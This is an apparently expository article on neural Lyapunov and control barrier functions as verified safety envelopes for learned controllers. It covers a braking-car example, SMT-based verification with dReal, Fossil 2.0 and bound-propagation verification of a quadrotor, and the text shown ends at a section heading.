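# Neural Lyapunov and barrier functions as formally verified safety envelopes

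## Certificate functions and how they keep a system safe

A neural Lyapunov function or neural barrier function is a neural network that assigns a number to every state of a physical system, such as a car, a drone or a power grid. Engineers can use these numbers to prove something about where the system can go. The underlying theory is more than a century old, and engineers write such functions by hand for simple machines. Training them as neural networks, then checking them with a program that can prove inequalities, is mostly work of the past decade. These functions, also called certificates, are useful for safety because the controller of a modern machine is often itself a neural network, which nobody can analyse in full. A certificate lets an engineer prove, without a full analysis of the controller, that the machine never enters a dangerous state.

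### State, dynamics, controller, envelope

Two numbers describe a car driving straight at a wall: its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v towards the wall, in metres per second. Together they are the car's *state*, written x, and its *state dimension* is two. The driver, or a computer, acts on the car through a *control input* u, here the braking in metres per second squared, with negative values for throttle. Tyres and road limit the braking to some maximum a. The *dynamics* are the equations for how the state changes. With a prime for "rate of change over time", they are

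d′ = −v and v′ = −u.

Most papers use the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u for the dynamics, where f(x) is the motion with no input and g(x) is the effect of the input. For the car, f is (−v, 0) and g is (0, −1). A *controller* is a rule that chooses u based on the state.

The car must never reach a state with d below zero. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside, so if the set contains no crash states, a car that starts in it never crashes. Such a set, together with the rule that keeps the car in it, is a *safety envelope*. We can't prove invariance by simulating every possible drive, because there are infinitely many. Certificate functions let us prove it by showing that an inequality holds at each state, without examining whole trajectories.

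### Lyapunov functions

The oldest certificate proves stability, meaning that the system settles at a target state x\*. A *Lyapunov function* V meets these conditions throughout some region around the target:

- V(x\*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V′ < 0 at every state other than x\*, where V′ = ∇V(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) and u is the controller's choice at x.

The gradient ∇V(x) lists the slope of V in each state variable. Multiplying it into the velocity of the state gives the rate at which V changes as the system moves, and nobody has to solve the equations of motion to compute it. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy: a system that keeps losing energy must come to rest. (If V′ is only known to be at or below zero, the system stays near the target but need not converge to it.)

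Cruise control is a small example. The state is just the speed v, the set speed is v\*, and the controller produces v′ = −k(v − v\*) for some positive k. The function V = (v − v\*)² is zero at the set speed and positive elsewhere. Its time derivative, V′ = −2k(v − v\*)², is negative except at the set speed.

For any level, the set of states where V is at or below that level is invariant, since V cannot rise. If such a set is bounded and fits inside the region where the conditions hold, every trajectory that starts in it converges to the target, so the set is part of the *region of attraction*.

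A Lyapunov function V can also be used to show safety if one of its level sets contains no unsafe state. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, object that this approach is too strict because it also makes every smaller level set invariant, so the system can only move inward. A car, for example, can avoid hitting a wall without approaching one particular spot.

### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

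A *barrier certificate* drops the target state. For a system whose controller is already fixed, it is a function B with B(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state, B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state, and B′ ≥ 0 along the system's motion. A trajectory that starts with B at or above zero can then never reach an unsafe state, because B would have to fall on the way. (Some authors, Dawson and colleagues among them, use the opposite sign. Here B at or above zero always means the inside.)

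The condition on B′ matters most at the edge of the set. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that the set where B ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when B′ ≥ 0 on its boundary, provided the gradient of B does not vanish there. Away from the boundary B may fall, so long as it stops falling in time. The modern definition, which Ames and colleagues trace through this history, builds that freedom in. It also leaves the controller open. A function B is a *control barrier function*, or CBF, if the set where B ≥ 0 contains no unsafe state and, for every x in that set,

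max over u in U of [ ∇B(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ] + α(B(x)) ≥ 0.

- U is the set of permitted inputs. For the car it runs up to full braking, a.
- The bracket is B′, the rate at which B changes under input u. The maximum picks the best permitted input, so the inequality only requires that *some* available action is good enough.
- α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(B) = kB with k positive.

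The inequality B′ ≥ −α(B) limits how fast B can fall. B can fall faster when the state is further inside the set, and it cannot fall at all at the boundary. With α(B) = kB, a controller that obeys this limit keeps B(t) at or above B(0)e^(−kt), so B never becomes negative.

### The braking car

The distance itself, B = d, is not a certificate for the car, although it is the obvious candidate and has the right sign everywhere. Under it, a car one centimetre from the wall at motorway speed would count as safe. The rate of change is B′ = −v, so at the wall, where d = 0 and therefore α(B) = 0, the inequality becomes −v ≥ 0, and any car still moving forward violates it. The input u does not appear in B′, because the brakes affect the distance only through the speed.

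The barrier function B = d would be enough if the controller could set the speed directly. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) starts with such a case, an object that must stay 3 metres from a wall, then drops it as unrealistic for machines that act through forces. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Chen, Jankovic and colleagues explain that an instant change of velocity needs infinite force, so assuming direct control of speed in effect means assuming unlimited braking force.

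Their remedy is to subtract the stopping distance. A car at speed v under full braking a travels v²/(2a) before it stops, so take

B = d − v²/(2a)

for a car moving towards the wall. Now B′ = −v + (v/a)u. Under full braking, u = a, this is exactly zero, and the inequality becomes α(B) ≥ 0, which holds wherever B ≥ 0. The best permitted input passes at every state in the set, and B is a valid CBF. The set contains no crash either, because d equals B plus v²/(2a), and neither term is negative.

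For example, if a = 5, v = 10, d = 12, and α(B) = B, the stopping distance is 100/10 = 10 metres, so B = 2. The rate of change is B′ = −10 + 2u, and the inequality becomes −10 + 2u + 2 ≥ 0. This gives u ≥ 4, so the car must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder.

A *safety filter* enforces this inequality by changing the action that another controller proposes as little as possible. Because the inequality is linear in u, the filter can find the smallest change by solving a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second. For the car, the filter applies the larger of the proposed braking and a(1 − B/v). At 10 metres per second, the lower limit on braking varies with distance as follows.

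| Distance d (m) | B | Least braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | −2.5 (some throttle allowed) |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 (full braking) |
| 9 | −1 | 5.5 (not available) |

The last row lies outside the set. From there a car under full braking still reaches the wall at about 3 metres per second.

The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α(B) = 3B, the car at 12 metres needs to brake at only 2 metres per second squared, and the hard braking comes later. The older condition, B′ ≥ 0 over the whole set, would require −10 + 2u ≥ 0, which means full braking even when the wall is a kilometre away. Ames and colleagues therefore call it stronger than necessary.

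### Why such functions are hard to find

The car is an easy case because the worst case is obvious and the formula for stopping distance is well known. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025), which designs brake controllers for roads with uneven grip, separates the *constraint set*, where the user wants the system to stay, from the set in which the available inputs can keep it. The constraint set is usually given, but the second set is hard to find, especially when the inputs have limits.

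Barrier functions can be hard to design by hand even for a small system. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, study adaptive cruise control, where the state consists of the speeds of two cars and the gap between them. The follower must keep a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel. If wheel force is unlimited, the gap minus 1.8 times the follower's speed works as a barrier function, but in simulation the resulting controller exceeded ordinary limits on acceleration and braking. To respect those limits, they assumed that both cars brake as hard as they can and computed the greatest loss of gap during the braking. The result has seven cases, depending on which car has the stronger brakes and how fast each is going. The derivation assumes point masses on a straight line and ignores reaction delay and air drag. The paper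 leaves open how to compute such functions for general systems. Dawson and colleagues say that even at its best, hand design takes "a good deal of intuition and luck".

One family of automatic methods solves a partial differential equation, the Hamilton–Jacobi equation, for the largest set in which the system can remain. Chen and colleagues say these methods are practical only up to about four state dimensions, because the computation required grows exponentially. They prefer to choose an emergency manoeuvre in advance, such as full braking, and have the controller simulate it from the current state at every step. A state is in the set if the simulated manoeuvre ends somewhere known to be safe without a violation on the way. For full braking, this gives exactly the car's B. The method requires continual simulation while the system runs, and its set is usually smaller than the largest possible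 one because it depends on how good the manoeuvre is.

*Sum-of-squares programming* instead searches for B among polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1², which proves that it is positive for every x without testing values. In the car example, d − B is v²/(2a), a square, so B ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0. For a general polynomial system with a fixed polynomial controller, Ames, Coogan and colleagues give two expressions that must both be sums of squares. One guarantees that B is negative wherever the system breaks its constraint, and the other guarantees that B′ + kB ≥ 0 wherever B ≥ 0. If B is given, a computer can search for the squares efficiently by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. If B is also unknown, the expressions contain products of unknowns, and semidefinite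 programming no longer applies directly. Engineers then usually hold one factor of each product fixed while solving for the other, swap the two, and repeat. They have obtained barrier functions for lane keeping and cruise control in this way.

When the search succeeds, it gives a proof that covers infinitely many states. But the method works only if every function involved is a polynomial. The dynamics of a car that steers include the sine and cosine of its heading, and friction or a neural controller is even further from polynomial form. The problem also grows quickly with dimension. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,820 in twelve. A failed search doesn't prove that no certificate exists, because some non-negative polynomials are not sums of squares, and a higher degree might have worked. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification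 of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, add that the user must carefully choose which terms the polynomial may contain.

They give these limits as the reason for representing B with a neural network. With a network, the dynamics need not be polynomial and the engineer need not guess the form of B in advance. A larger network can also represent a more complicated boundary, which may allow a larger safe set. However, training produces only a candidate function, without the proof that sum-of-squares programming provides.

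### Why a low training loss proves nothing

To train the network, a program samples a large number of states. It adds a penalty for each unsafe state where B is not negative, each starting state where B is negative, and each state inside the set where no permitted input satisfies the CBF inequality. It then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total penalty. A total of zero means that the conditions hold at the sampled states, but it does not guarantee that they hold at the states in between unless something else limits how the network can behave there.

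The car shows how bad this can be. Suppose the samples all lie at whole-number speeds, at as many distances as one likes, and suppose training with a = 5 produces

B̃ = d − v²/10 + 3 sin²(πv).

The last term and its slope are zero at every whole-number speed, so B̃ matches the correct B in value and gradient at every sample, and the training loss is zero. At 9.5 metres per second the last term is 3. A car at that speed and 6.1 metres from the wall has B̃ = 0.075 and counts as safe, although it needs just over 9 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 5.4 metres per second under full braking.

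The loss does not rule out bumps in other gaps, although random samples would catch this one and a trained network is unlikely to take this exact shape. Further testing does not rule them out either. Chen and colleagues note that a barrier function that performs well in its test cases is not guaranteed to do so in untested ones.

A bound on steepness lets us extend checks at individual points to the whole state space. A function has *Lipschitz constant* L if its value changes by at most L per unit of distance in the state space. If the quantity under test is at least c at some point, it cannot fall below zero within a distance c/L of that point. So if we cover the state space with a grid whose spacing is about c/L and find that the quantity is at least c at every grid point, the inequality holds everywhere. This is a valid proof, and the computation is practical for the car.

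Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) count the grid points in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. If each state variable runs from 0 to 1, the grid has L/c points along each axis and about (L/c)^d in all, where d is now the state dimension and not the distance to a wall. With L = 10 and a precision of c = 0.1, there are 100 points per axis. Two dimensions need ten thousand points. Six need 10¹², which take about a quarter of an hour to check at a billion per second. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, has twelve dimensions in the usual model (position, velocity, orientation and rotation, three numbers each). It needs 10²⁴ points, which take about 32 million years to check at the same rate. A steeper network has a larger L and so needs even more points.

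Henzinger and colleagues also observe that checking a single trajectory takes only L/c points, because a trajectory is a curve. But nobody knows the trajectory in advance, so a proof made before deployment has to cover the whole space. Practical verifiers avoid the uniform grid by proving the inequality for whole regions at a time and spending effort only where it is close to failing. Many methods alternate these checks with further training on the counterexamples found. These techniques slow the growth in computation with dimension, but that growth remains the main obstacle in the field.

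### The learned core and the verified wrapper

A barrier function lets engineers prove a system safe without verifying its trained controller. This controller, the *learned core*, has perhaps millions of weights and no proof of anything. A *wrapper* around it holds the barrier function and the safety filter, and is small enough to verify. In the braking example, the wrapper computes a(1 − B/v) and does not let the braking drop below that value. The proof that the car never hits the wall uses the dynamics, the limit a and the function B, but not how the core chose its action, so it holds even if the core proposes actions at random. The engineer can therefore retrain or replace the core without redoing the proof.

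Control engineers used this arrangement before they used neural networks in it. Chen and colleagues describe a control barrier function (CBF) as a supervisor on top of a "legacy controller", the one already in place. In *Safety-Critical Traffic Control by Connected Automated Vehicles* (2023), a hand-designed controller smooths traffic but does not necessarily avoid collisions, and a filter corrects it when needed. In the related Simplex architecture, a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions.

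The wrapper guarantees only safety. If the core always commands full throttle, the system will stop short of the wall but never get anywhere useful. The guarantee also depends on B being a valid CBF. If it is not, at some state no permitted input will satisfy the inequality, as in the last row of the table, and by then it may be too late for any input to keep the system safe.

With a hand-derived B, the core and the wrapper are clearly separate because everything learned is in the core and everything in the wrapper is short enough for a person to read. A neural barrier function puts a trained network inside the wrapper, and it is disputed whether the two are still separate in that case. At the least, the wrapper's guarantee then depends on a verifier's proof about thousands of weights that no person can check by reading.

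## Neural Lyapunov Control and the SMT solver

In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, presented at NeurIPS in December 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020) train a neural Lyapunov function and then use a general-purpose solver to prove that it meets the Lyapunov conditions. Both parts of this approach had precedents. Kapinski and colleagues in 2014, and later Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, had alternated between a program that proposes a certificate and one that looks for faults in it, but their certificates were polynomials. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause had trained neural Lyapunov functions in 2018 but checked them only by sampling.

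Polynomials can fail as Lyapunov functions even for very simple systems. The system x′ = −x + xy, y′ = −y converges to the origin from every starting state, yet Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved in 2011 that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it over the whole plane.

### Training the function and the controller together

Put the target state at the origin. The training program draws N sample states x₁, …, x_N and computes a loss, the *Lyapunov risk*:

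L = (1/N) Σ [ max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, V′(xᵢ)) ] + V(0)².

The first term penalises samples where V is negative, the second penalises samples where V rises along the motion, and the last penalises a nonzero V at the target. V′ depends on both V and the controller, because the controller affects how the state moves. Changing either one can therefore lower the loss, and each step of gradient descent updates both.

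Chang and colleagues start V from random weights and the controller from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the textbook controller for a linear approximation of the system near its target. They found it hard to learn the controller from a random start. In their experiments the trained controller stays linear, so each force is a weighted sum of the state variables. The network for V uses the smooth function tanh in its hidden neurons because the solver needs the derivative of V at every state, and the more common ReLU has a kink where the derivative is undefined.

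Zero loss is weak evidence that the Lyapunov conditions hold, even at the sampled points. A network that outputs V = 0 everywhere has zero loss because V is never negative and never increases, but it does not certify stability.

### The search for a violating state

An *SMT solver* (for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula true. Chang and colleagues give it the negation of what they want to prove:

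(Σ xⱼ² ≥ ε) and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V′(x) ≥ 0),

where the sum runs over the state variables and x ranges over a bounded region. The first bracket leaves out a small ball around the target. If the formula has no solution, the conditions hold at every other state in the region. Training and checking then alternate in a *learner-verifier loop*:

1. Train V and the controller on the current samples.
2. Run the solver on the formula for this V and this controller.
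3. If the solver finds a violating state, add it to the samples and return to step 1.
4. If it proves that there is none, stop.

The counterexamples need no labels, because the loss formula applies to any state. They also direct training to states where the candidate fails, which random sampling may take a long time to find.

The task has the form "there are weights such that, for every state, the conditions hold". *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) places a search of this form, done entirely by a solver, in a complexity class one level above that of a single check. The loop instead searches for weights with gradient descent, which is fast but proves nothing, and uses the solver only to check the conditions for every state. The drawback of this approach is that the loop may never end.

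### The two answers of dReal

The solver in these experiments is dReal, which accepts formulas over the real numbers with functions such as sine and tanh. No program can decide all formulas that contain the sine function. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get around this by changing the question slightly. The user picks a small tolerance δ, and the solver returns one of two answers:

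- *unsat*: no state in the region satisfies the formula;
- *δ-sat*: some state satisfies a looser version of the formula, in which every inequality has slack δ.

The looser version of the condition V′ ≥ 0 is V′ ≥ −δ. Suppose δ = 0.01 and the maximum of V′ over the region is −0.005. The definition then permits either answer, "unsat" because there is no violation and "δ-sat" because the looser formula has a solution. If V′ never exceeds −0.02, only "unsat" is correct, and if V′ reaches 0.001 somewhere, only "δ-sat" is correct.

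The tolerance therefore affects only the "δ-sat" answer. "Unsat" proves the original inequalities with no slack. "δ-sat" may be a false alarm, which wastes time by sending the loop back to train a function that may already have been valid, but it cannot lead to a false certificate.

### The excluded ball

At the target, V and V′ are both zero, so the formula "V ≤ 0 or V′ ≥ 0" is true there for every correct Lyapunov function. Excluding that point alone is not enough for dReal. In the cruise-control example, V′ = −2k(v − v\*)². With k = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, V′ is above −δ at every speed within 0.1 metres per second of the set speed, and dReal may report a violation at any of these speeds. Chang and colleagues therefore exclude the whole ball and choose δ much smaller than ε. They regard differences inside the ball as physically insignificant.

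The ball changes what the proof establishes. Every trajectory that starts in a certified level set reaches the ball, because V keeps falling until it does. Inside the ball V may rise, so the trajectory may leave, but V then falls again. Once the trajectory has reached the ball, it stays within the smallest level set that encloses the ball, provided that this set fits inside the region. It might still circle near the target forever without settling on it. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) covers a relaxed notion of this kind, called ε-stability, which Gao and others introduced in 2019 to make proofs robust to numerical error. The abstract of *Neural Lyapunov Control* calls the system "provably stable" without this qualification.

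The published weights show that rounding does not fully explain the gap. The solver's formula omits the condition V(0) = 0, which only the loss encourages. For the pendulum network in the *Neural Lyapunov Control Appendix*, V(0) is about 0.21. This offset alone would be harmless, since subtracting a constant from V does not change V′. But the slope of V at the target is about 0.007 per radian instead of zero, so some states right beside the target have a lower V than the target. A trajectory that converges to the target from one of these states must raise V. The textbook conditions therefore fail inside the ball, although the system may well be stable there.

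A separate argument can prove convergence inside the small ball around the target that the SMT solver does not check. Near the target, almost any smooth system behaves like its linear approximation, for which an engineer can compute a quadratic Lyapunov function directly. If the region certified by this function contains the ball, every trajectory that reaches the ball also converges to the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses this approach. An SMT solver checks the Lyapunov conditions outside the ball, and the proof assumes a quadratic Lyapunov function near the target.

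### What the 2019 experiments certified

| System | State dimension | Hidden neurons | Radius of the region checked | Learning time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | 6 | 25.5 | 0.6 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 36.3 | 0.2 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 6,000 | 458.27 |
| Ducted fan (a hovering aircraft) | 6 | 6 | not stated | 1,455.16 | 50.84 |

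Chang and colleagues give no unit for the times, which are presumably seconds. They also give a Lyapunov function for a three-link robot with six state dimensions, but report no times for it. For the ducted fan and the linked robots, they relaxed the conditions slightly at the end of training to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so those proofs are weaker than the one for the pendulum.

For the two-link robot the excluded ball is not obviously negligible either. With ε = 0.01 as a bound on squared distance, as in the formula, the ball has a radius of 0.1 inside a region of radius 0.5. (The paper's pseudocode calls ε itself the radius, which would make the ball ten times narrower.)

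The main claim of "Neural Lyapunov Control" is that its regions of attraction are 300% to 600% larger than those from LQR. For the pendulum, it gives the sum-of-squares region as an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2, and the LQR region as an ellipse with diameters of 6 and 0.1. The neural function meets the Lyapunov conditions throughout a disc of radius 6, but its region of attraction is only the largest level set that fits inside the disc. The comparison with sum-of-squares programming is hard to trust because the text reports that the polynomial passed the solver's complete check, while a figure caption reports that many trajectories escape from its region. These cannot both be true of the same region under the same controller.

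The pendulum is also easier than it sounds because its motor has no torque limit, and a limit on the input was the hard part of the braking car. The learned controller applies about 23 newton-metres of torque per radian of tilt, while gravity exerts at most about 0.74 newton-metres on this pendulum, so the controller overpowers gravity at every angle. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) described the 2019 results as linear controllers for simple nonlinear systems, which seems fair. The method also needs smooth equations of motion that the engineer already knows. A referee whose comments appear in NeurIPS's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) raised this at the time, giving walking robots as an example of motion that isn't smooth.

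### Fossil and Fossil 2.0

Abate, Ahmed and colleagues turned the same kind of loop into a reusable tool, Fossil, in 2021. The first version produced Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates for systems whose behaviour was already fixed. *Fossil 2.0* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023) extended the tool to seven properties and added controller training. The table describes each property and gives one benchmark for it. Times are means over the successful runs out of ten.

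| Property | What the certificate proves | State dimension | Mean time (s) | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Trajectories from some region around the target converge to it | 3 | 0.45 | 100% |
| Region of attraction | Trajectories from a region that the user specifies converge | 3 | 42.27 | 100% |
| Safety | No trajectory from the starting set ever enters the unsafe set | 8 | 124.29 | 70% |
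| Stable while avoid | Convergence and safety together | 3 | 2.66 | 90% |
| Reach while avoid | The system reaches a goal set in finite time and stays safe until then | 3 | 15.18 | 90% |
| Reach and stay while avoid | As above, and it then remains in a final set | 3 | 28.82 | 100% |
| Reach, avoid and remain | As above, with a goal set that the user specifies | 2 | 25.34 | 100% |

Plain "reach while avoid" permits a crash after arrival, which is why the last two properties exist.

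Fossil 2.0 lets the user choose between Z3, which handles polynomials, and dReal or CVC5, which also handle functions such as sine and tanh (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2025, *A general framework for verification and control of dynamical models*). A network whose neurons square their inputs is a polynomial, so for polynomial dynamics the user can run Z3 and keep the target's neighbourhood in the region being checked. With dReal, the tool still has to exclude that neighbourhood for Lyapunov functions, and one worked example removes a ball of radius 0.01 from a disc of radius 1. Fossil 2.0 does, however, guarantee that V(0) = 0 by using networks with no constant terms and activation functions that are zero at zero.

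The improvement over the first version is largest for barrier certificates. On one two-dimensional benchmark, using a network with two layers of ten neurons, the success rate rose from 50% to 100% and the mean time fell from 102 to 29 seconds. Edwards and colleagues attribute this to a better loss, better exchange of information between learner and verifier, and cleaner code.

Their longest example is again an inverted pendulum, with friction. Fossil 2.0 took 50 seconds to find a linear controller and two certificate networks. The networks prove that a state starting anywhere in a box of ±2 never leaves a box of ±3, reaches ±0.1 and then stays within ±0.2. One of the model's two control inputs changes the angle directly rather than through the angular velocity. Chen and colleagues criticise assumptions of this kind as requiring infinite force.

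In both Fossil 2.0 and the 2019 method, the proof covers one controller, so the solver has to run again if the engineer retrains it. Neither produces a control barrier function that could supervise an arbitrary learned core.

### A quadratic term and a wider network

By November 2025 some researchers were still using dReal for this job. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, work with systems that are already stable and try to certify as much of the region of attraction as possible. Their function is

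V(x) = (φ(x) − φ(0))² + xᵀPx,

where φ is a network with 512 tanh neurons and P is a positive definite matrix, which means that xᵀPx is positive everywhere except at the origin. V is then zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, and only V′ < 0 remains to prove.

They choose P so that near the target V′ equals −α‖x‖² plus terms that shrink faster than ‖x‖², with α > 0. Bounding those terms gives a radius within which V′ is guaranteed to be negative. This argument covers the ball without the solver and restores the full claim of convergence to the target. It requires twice-differentiable dynamics and a stable linear approximation.

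Training uses a grid of 50 × 50 states and maximises the number of grid points in the certified region. dReal then checks a small square around each of these points, and the checks can run in parallel. When a check fails, the method drops that point and every point with a higher V, shrinking the region to a lower level set without retraining. In the experiments, all the failures were at the edge of the region. On both test systems, one of them the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, the verified region was larger than those from two quadratic functions.

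The network is about 85 times wider than the one used for the pendulum in 2019, but both test systems have only two state dimensions, and the paper reports no solver times.

### Why the solver slows down, and what a timeout means

dReal works on boxes of states. From the range of each variable in a box, it computes guaranteed ranges for V and V′. If these rule out a violation, it discards the box, and otherwise it splits the box and tries again.

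The computed ranges are often much wider than the true ones, because the arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as independent. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − x gets the range −1 to 1. A neural V is a sum of many terms in the same variables, with positive and negative weights that partly cancel. V′ multiplies the derivatives of those terms by the dynamics. Each added neuron tends to widen the ranges, so the solver needs smaller boxes to reach a decision. With n state dimensions, halving the width of every box multiplies the number of boxes by 2ⁿ, as with a uniform grid.

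An algorithm that avoids this in every case is unlikely, because Gao and colleagues prove that the question is NP-complete, even with the tolerance, for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Factors other than dimension also affect solving time. In the 2019 experiments, dReal took nine times as long for the four-dimensional robot as for the six-dimensional fan. The only eight-dimensional benchmark in the Fossil 2.0 table has a certificate that is linear in the state, yet the solver still accounted for about three quarters of the time. Vertovec and colleagues replace the general-purpose solver with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed bounds on a network layer by layer.

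When dReal runs out of time, it has neither proved the conditions nor found a violation. The candidate may be valid, or it may fail in a box that the solver never reached, so a timeout cannot be treated as a pass. A genuine counterexample refutes only one function, since another V might certify the same system. Fossil 2.0 can also fail by reaching its limit of 25 or 100 rounds without a proof. In ten runs on the eight-dimensional benchmark that differed only in their random seeds, three failed, although the other seven each found a certificate for the same system.

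## A quadrotor stabilised from partial measurements

A drone in flight rarely measures its full state. Its sensors supply some quantities, a program estimates the rest, and the controller acts on the estimate. A stability proof must therefore cover the estimator's errors as well as the drone's motion, which doubles the state dimension. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) gave such a proof for a simplified quadrotor whose state and estimation errors together have eight dimensions. Instead of an SMT solver, they used alpha-beta-CROWN, a neural-network verifier that had already worked on large image-recognition models.

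They dropped the solver because it slows down badly when the formulas for the controller, estimator, sensor, dynamics and Lyapunov function are nested. They also write that the 2019 method of Chang and colleagues struggled beyond two dimensions, and cite reported errors and trouble reproducing it. They have a competing method, but their criticism is still a reason for caution about the 2019 results in four and six dimensions.

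### The quadrotor and its trained parts

The quadrotor model moves in a vertical plane, has two rotor thrusts as inputs, and should cruise one metre above the ground. Horizontal position does not matter here, so the state x consists of height relative to the target, tilt, vertical speed and rate of rotation. Instead of the state, the controller receives lidar readings of the distance to the ground along six rays. Each reading depends on the height divided by the cosine of the ray's angle, cut off at 5 metres. This formula is not a polynomial, so sum-of-squares programming cannot handle it.

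In discrete time, the state one step after x is x⁺ = f(x, u), and the lidar readings are y = h(x). Training produces three functions together.

- The *observer* keeps an estimate x̂ of the state. At each step it moves the estimate forward with the equations of motion and then adds a correction, φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0), where φ is a neural network. If the readings match what the estimate predicts, the two terms cancel. A perfect estimate therefore stays perfect, whatever the weights of φ.
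- The *controller* is a network that maps the estimate and the raw readings to the two thrusts. Its last step clips them to the rotor limits.
- The *Lyapunov function* is V(s) = sᵀ(εI + RᵀR)s, where s = (x, e) joins the true state to the estimation error e = x̂ − x, R is a trained 8 × 8 matrix and ε is a small positive number. V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any R.

The controller and the observer are neural networks with two layers of eight neurons each, which implies a few hundred weights altogether. The neurons are leaky ReLUs, which pass positive inputs unchanged and shrink negative ones by a constant factor. The Lyapunov function that certifies the stability of the quadrotor with these networks is a learned quadratic rather than a neural network. Yang and colleagues trained neural Lyapunov functions for smaller systems, but they say that quadratic ones are often easier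 to train.

The proof covers a box of states around the target: height within 10 centimetres, tilt within 36 degrees, vertical speed within 0.2 metres per second and rotation within 36 degrees per second, with estimation errors up to half of each limit. Verification took 8.9 hours. Yang and colleagues show the certified region of attraction only as two-dimensional slices, which they call "decently large", and don't give its volume. The model has exact dynamics and noise-free readings, so the only uncertainty is in the starting state and estimate.

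They also certified, in 94 seconds, a pendulum controller that uses only measurements of the angle. The pendulum's motor can supply only a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts, so the controller can't overpower gravity as the one from 2019 did.

### Linear bound propagation

*Linear bound propagation* carries linear functions through a formula instead of dReal's ranges, so it keeps much of the dependence between the formula's parts. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial from May 2026, set out the procedure. To find a lower bound on a network's output F over a box of inputs:

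1. Find a range [l, u] for the input z of every neuron.
2. On that range, enclose the neuron's function between two straight lines. For a ReLU, max(0, z), with l below zero and u above it, the upper line is the chord u(z − l)/(u − l). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 will do as the lower one. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the ReLU is already a straight line there and the enclosure is exact.
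3. Start from the output and substitute backwards, layer by layer. Where a neuron enters with a positive coefficient, put in its lower line, and where the coefficient is negative, put in its upper line.
4. At the input, the result is a linear function a·x + b that lies below F throughout the box. Its minimum is at a corner, which takes the low end of each variable with a positive coefficient and the high end of each variable with a negative one.

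If that minimum is positive, F is positive on the whole box. One pass costs about as much as computing a gradient.

A small case can be done by hand. The task is to prove that

F(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

is above zero for x between −1 and 1. (F is 1.2 − |x|, so its true minimum is 0.2.) With ranges alone, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, and the lower bound is 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. The attempt fails because the two ReLUs cannot both equal 1, and the ranges do not record this.

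With linear bounds, both ReLUs have negative coefficients, so both need their upper lines. The input of each runs from −1 to 1. The chord for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2 and the chord for ReLU(−x) is (−x + 1)/2. Substituting gives

F(x) ≥ 1.2 − (x + 1)/2 − (1 − x)/2 = 0.2.

The two x terms cancel, and the proof succeeds in one pass. In this example the bound equals the true minimum, which is not typical of larger networks.

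The free slope α matters when a ReLU enters with a positive coefficient. For example, 0.1 + ReLU(x) − x/2 has a true minimum of 0.1 on the same interval. With α = 0 the lower bound is 0.1 − x/2, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1, and with α = 1 it is 0.1 + x/2, which falls to −0.4 at x = −1. With α = 1/2 the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1. The "alpha" in the verifier's name refers to a step that searches for good slopes.

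Besides ReLUs, the Lyapunov condition contains sines and cosines from the quadrotor's dynamics, which the verifier encloses between tangents and chords. It also contains products of state variables, because V is quadratic. If x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound, xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂. Three similar products give another lower bound and two upper bounds. With these bounds, steps 3 and 4 apply to the whole expression, from the lidar formula through both networks to V at the next state.

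### Branch-and-bound

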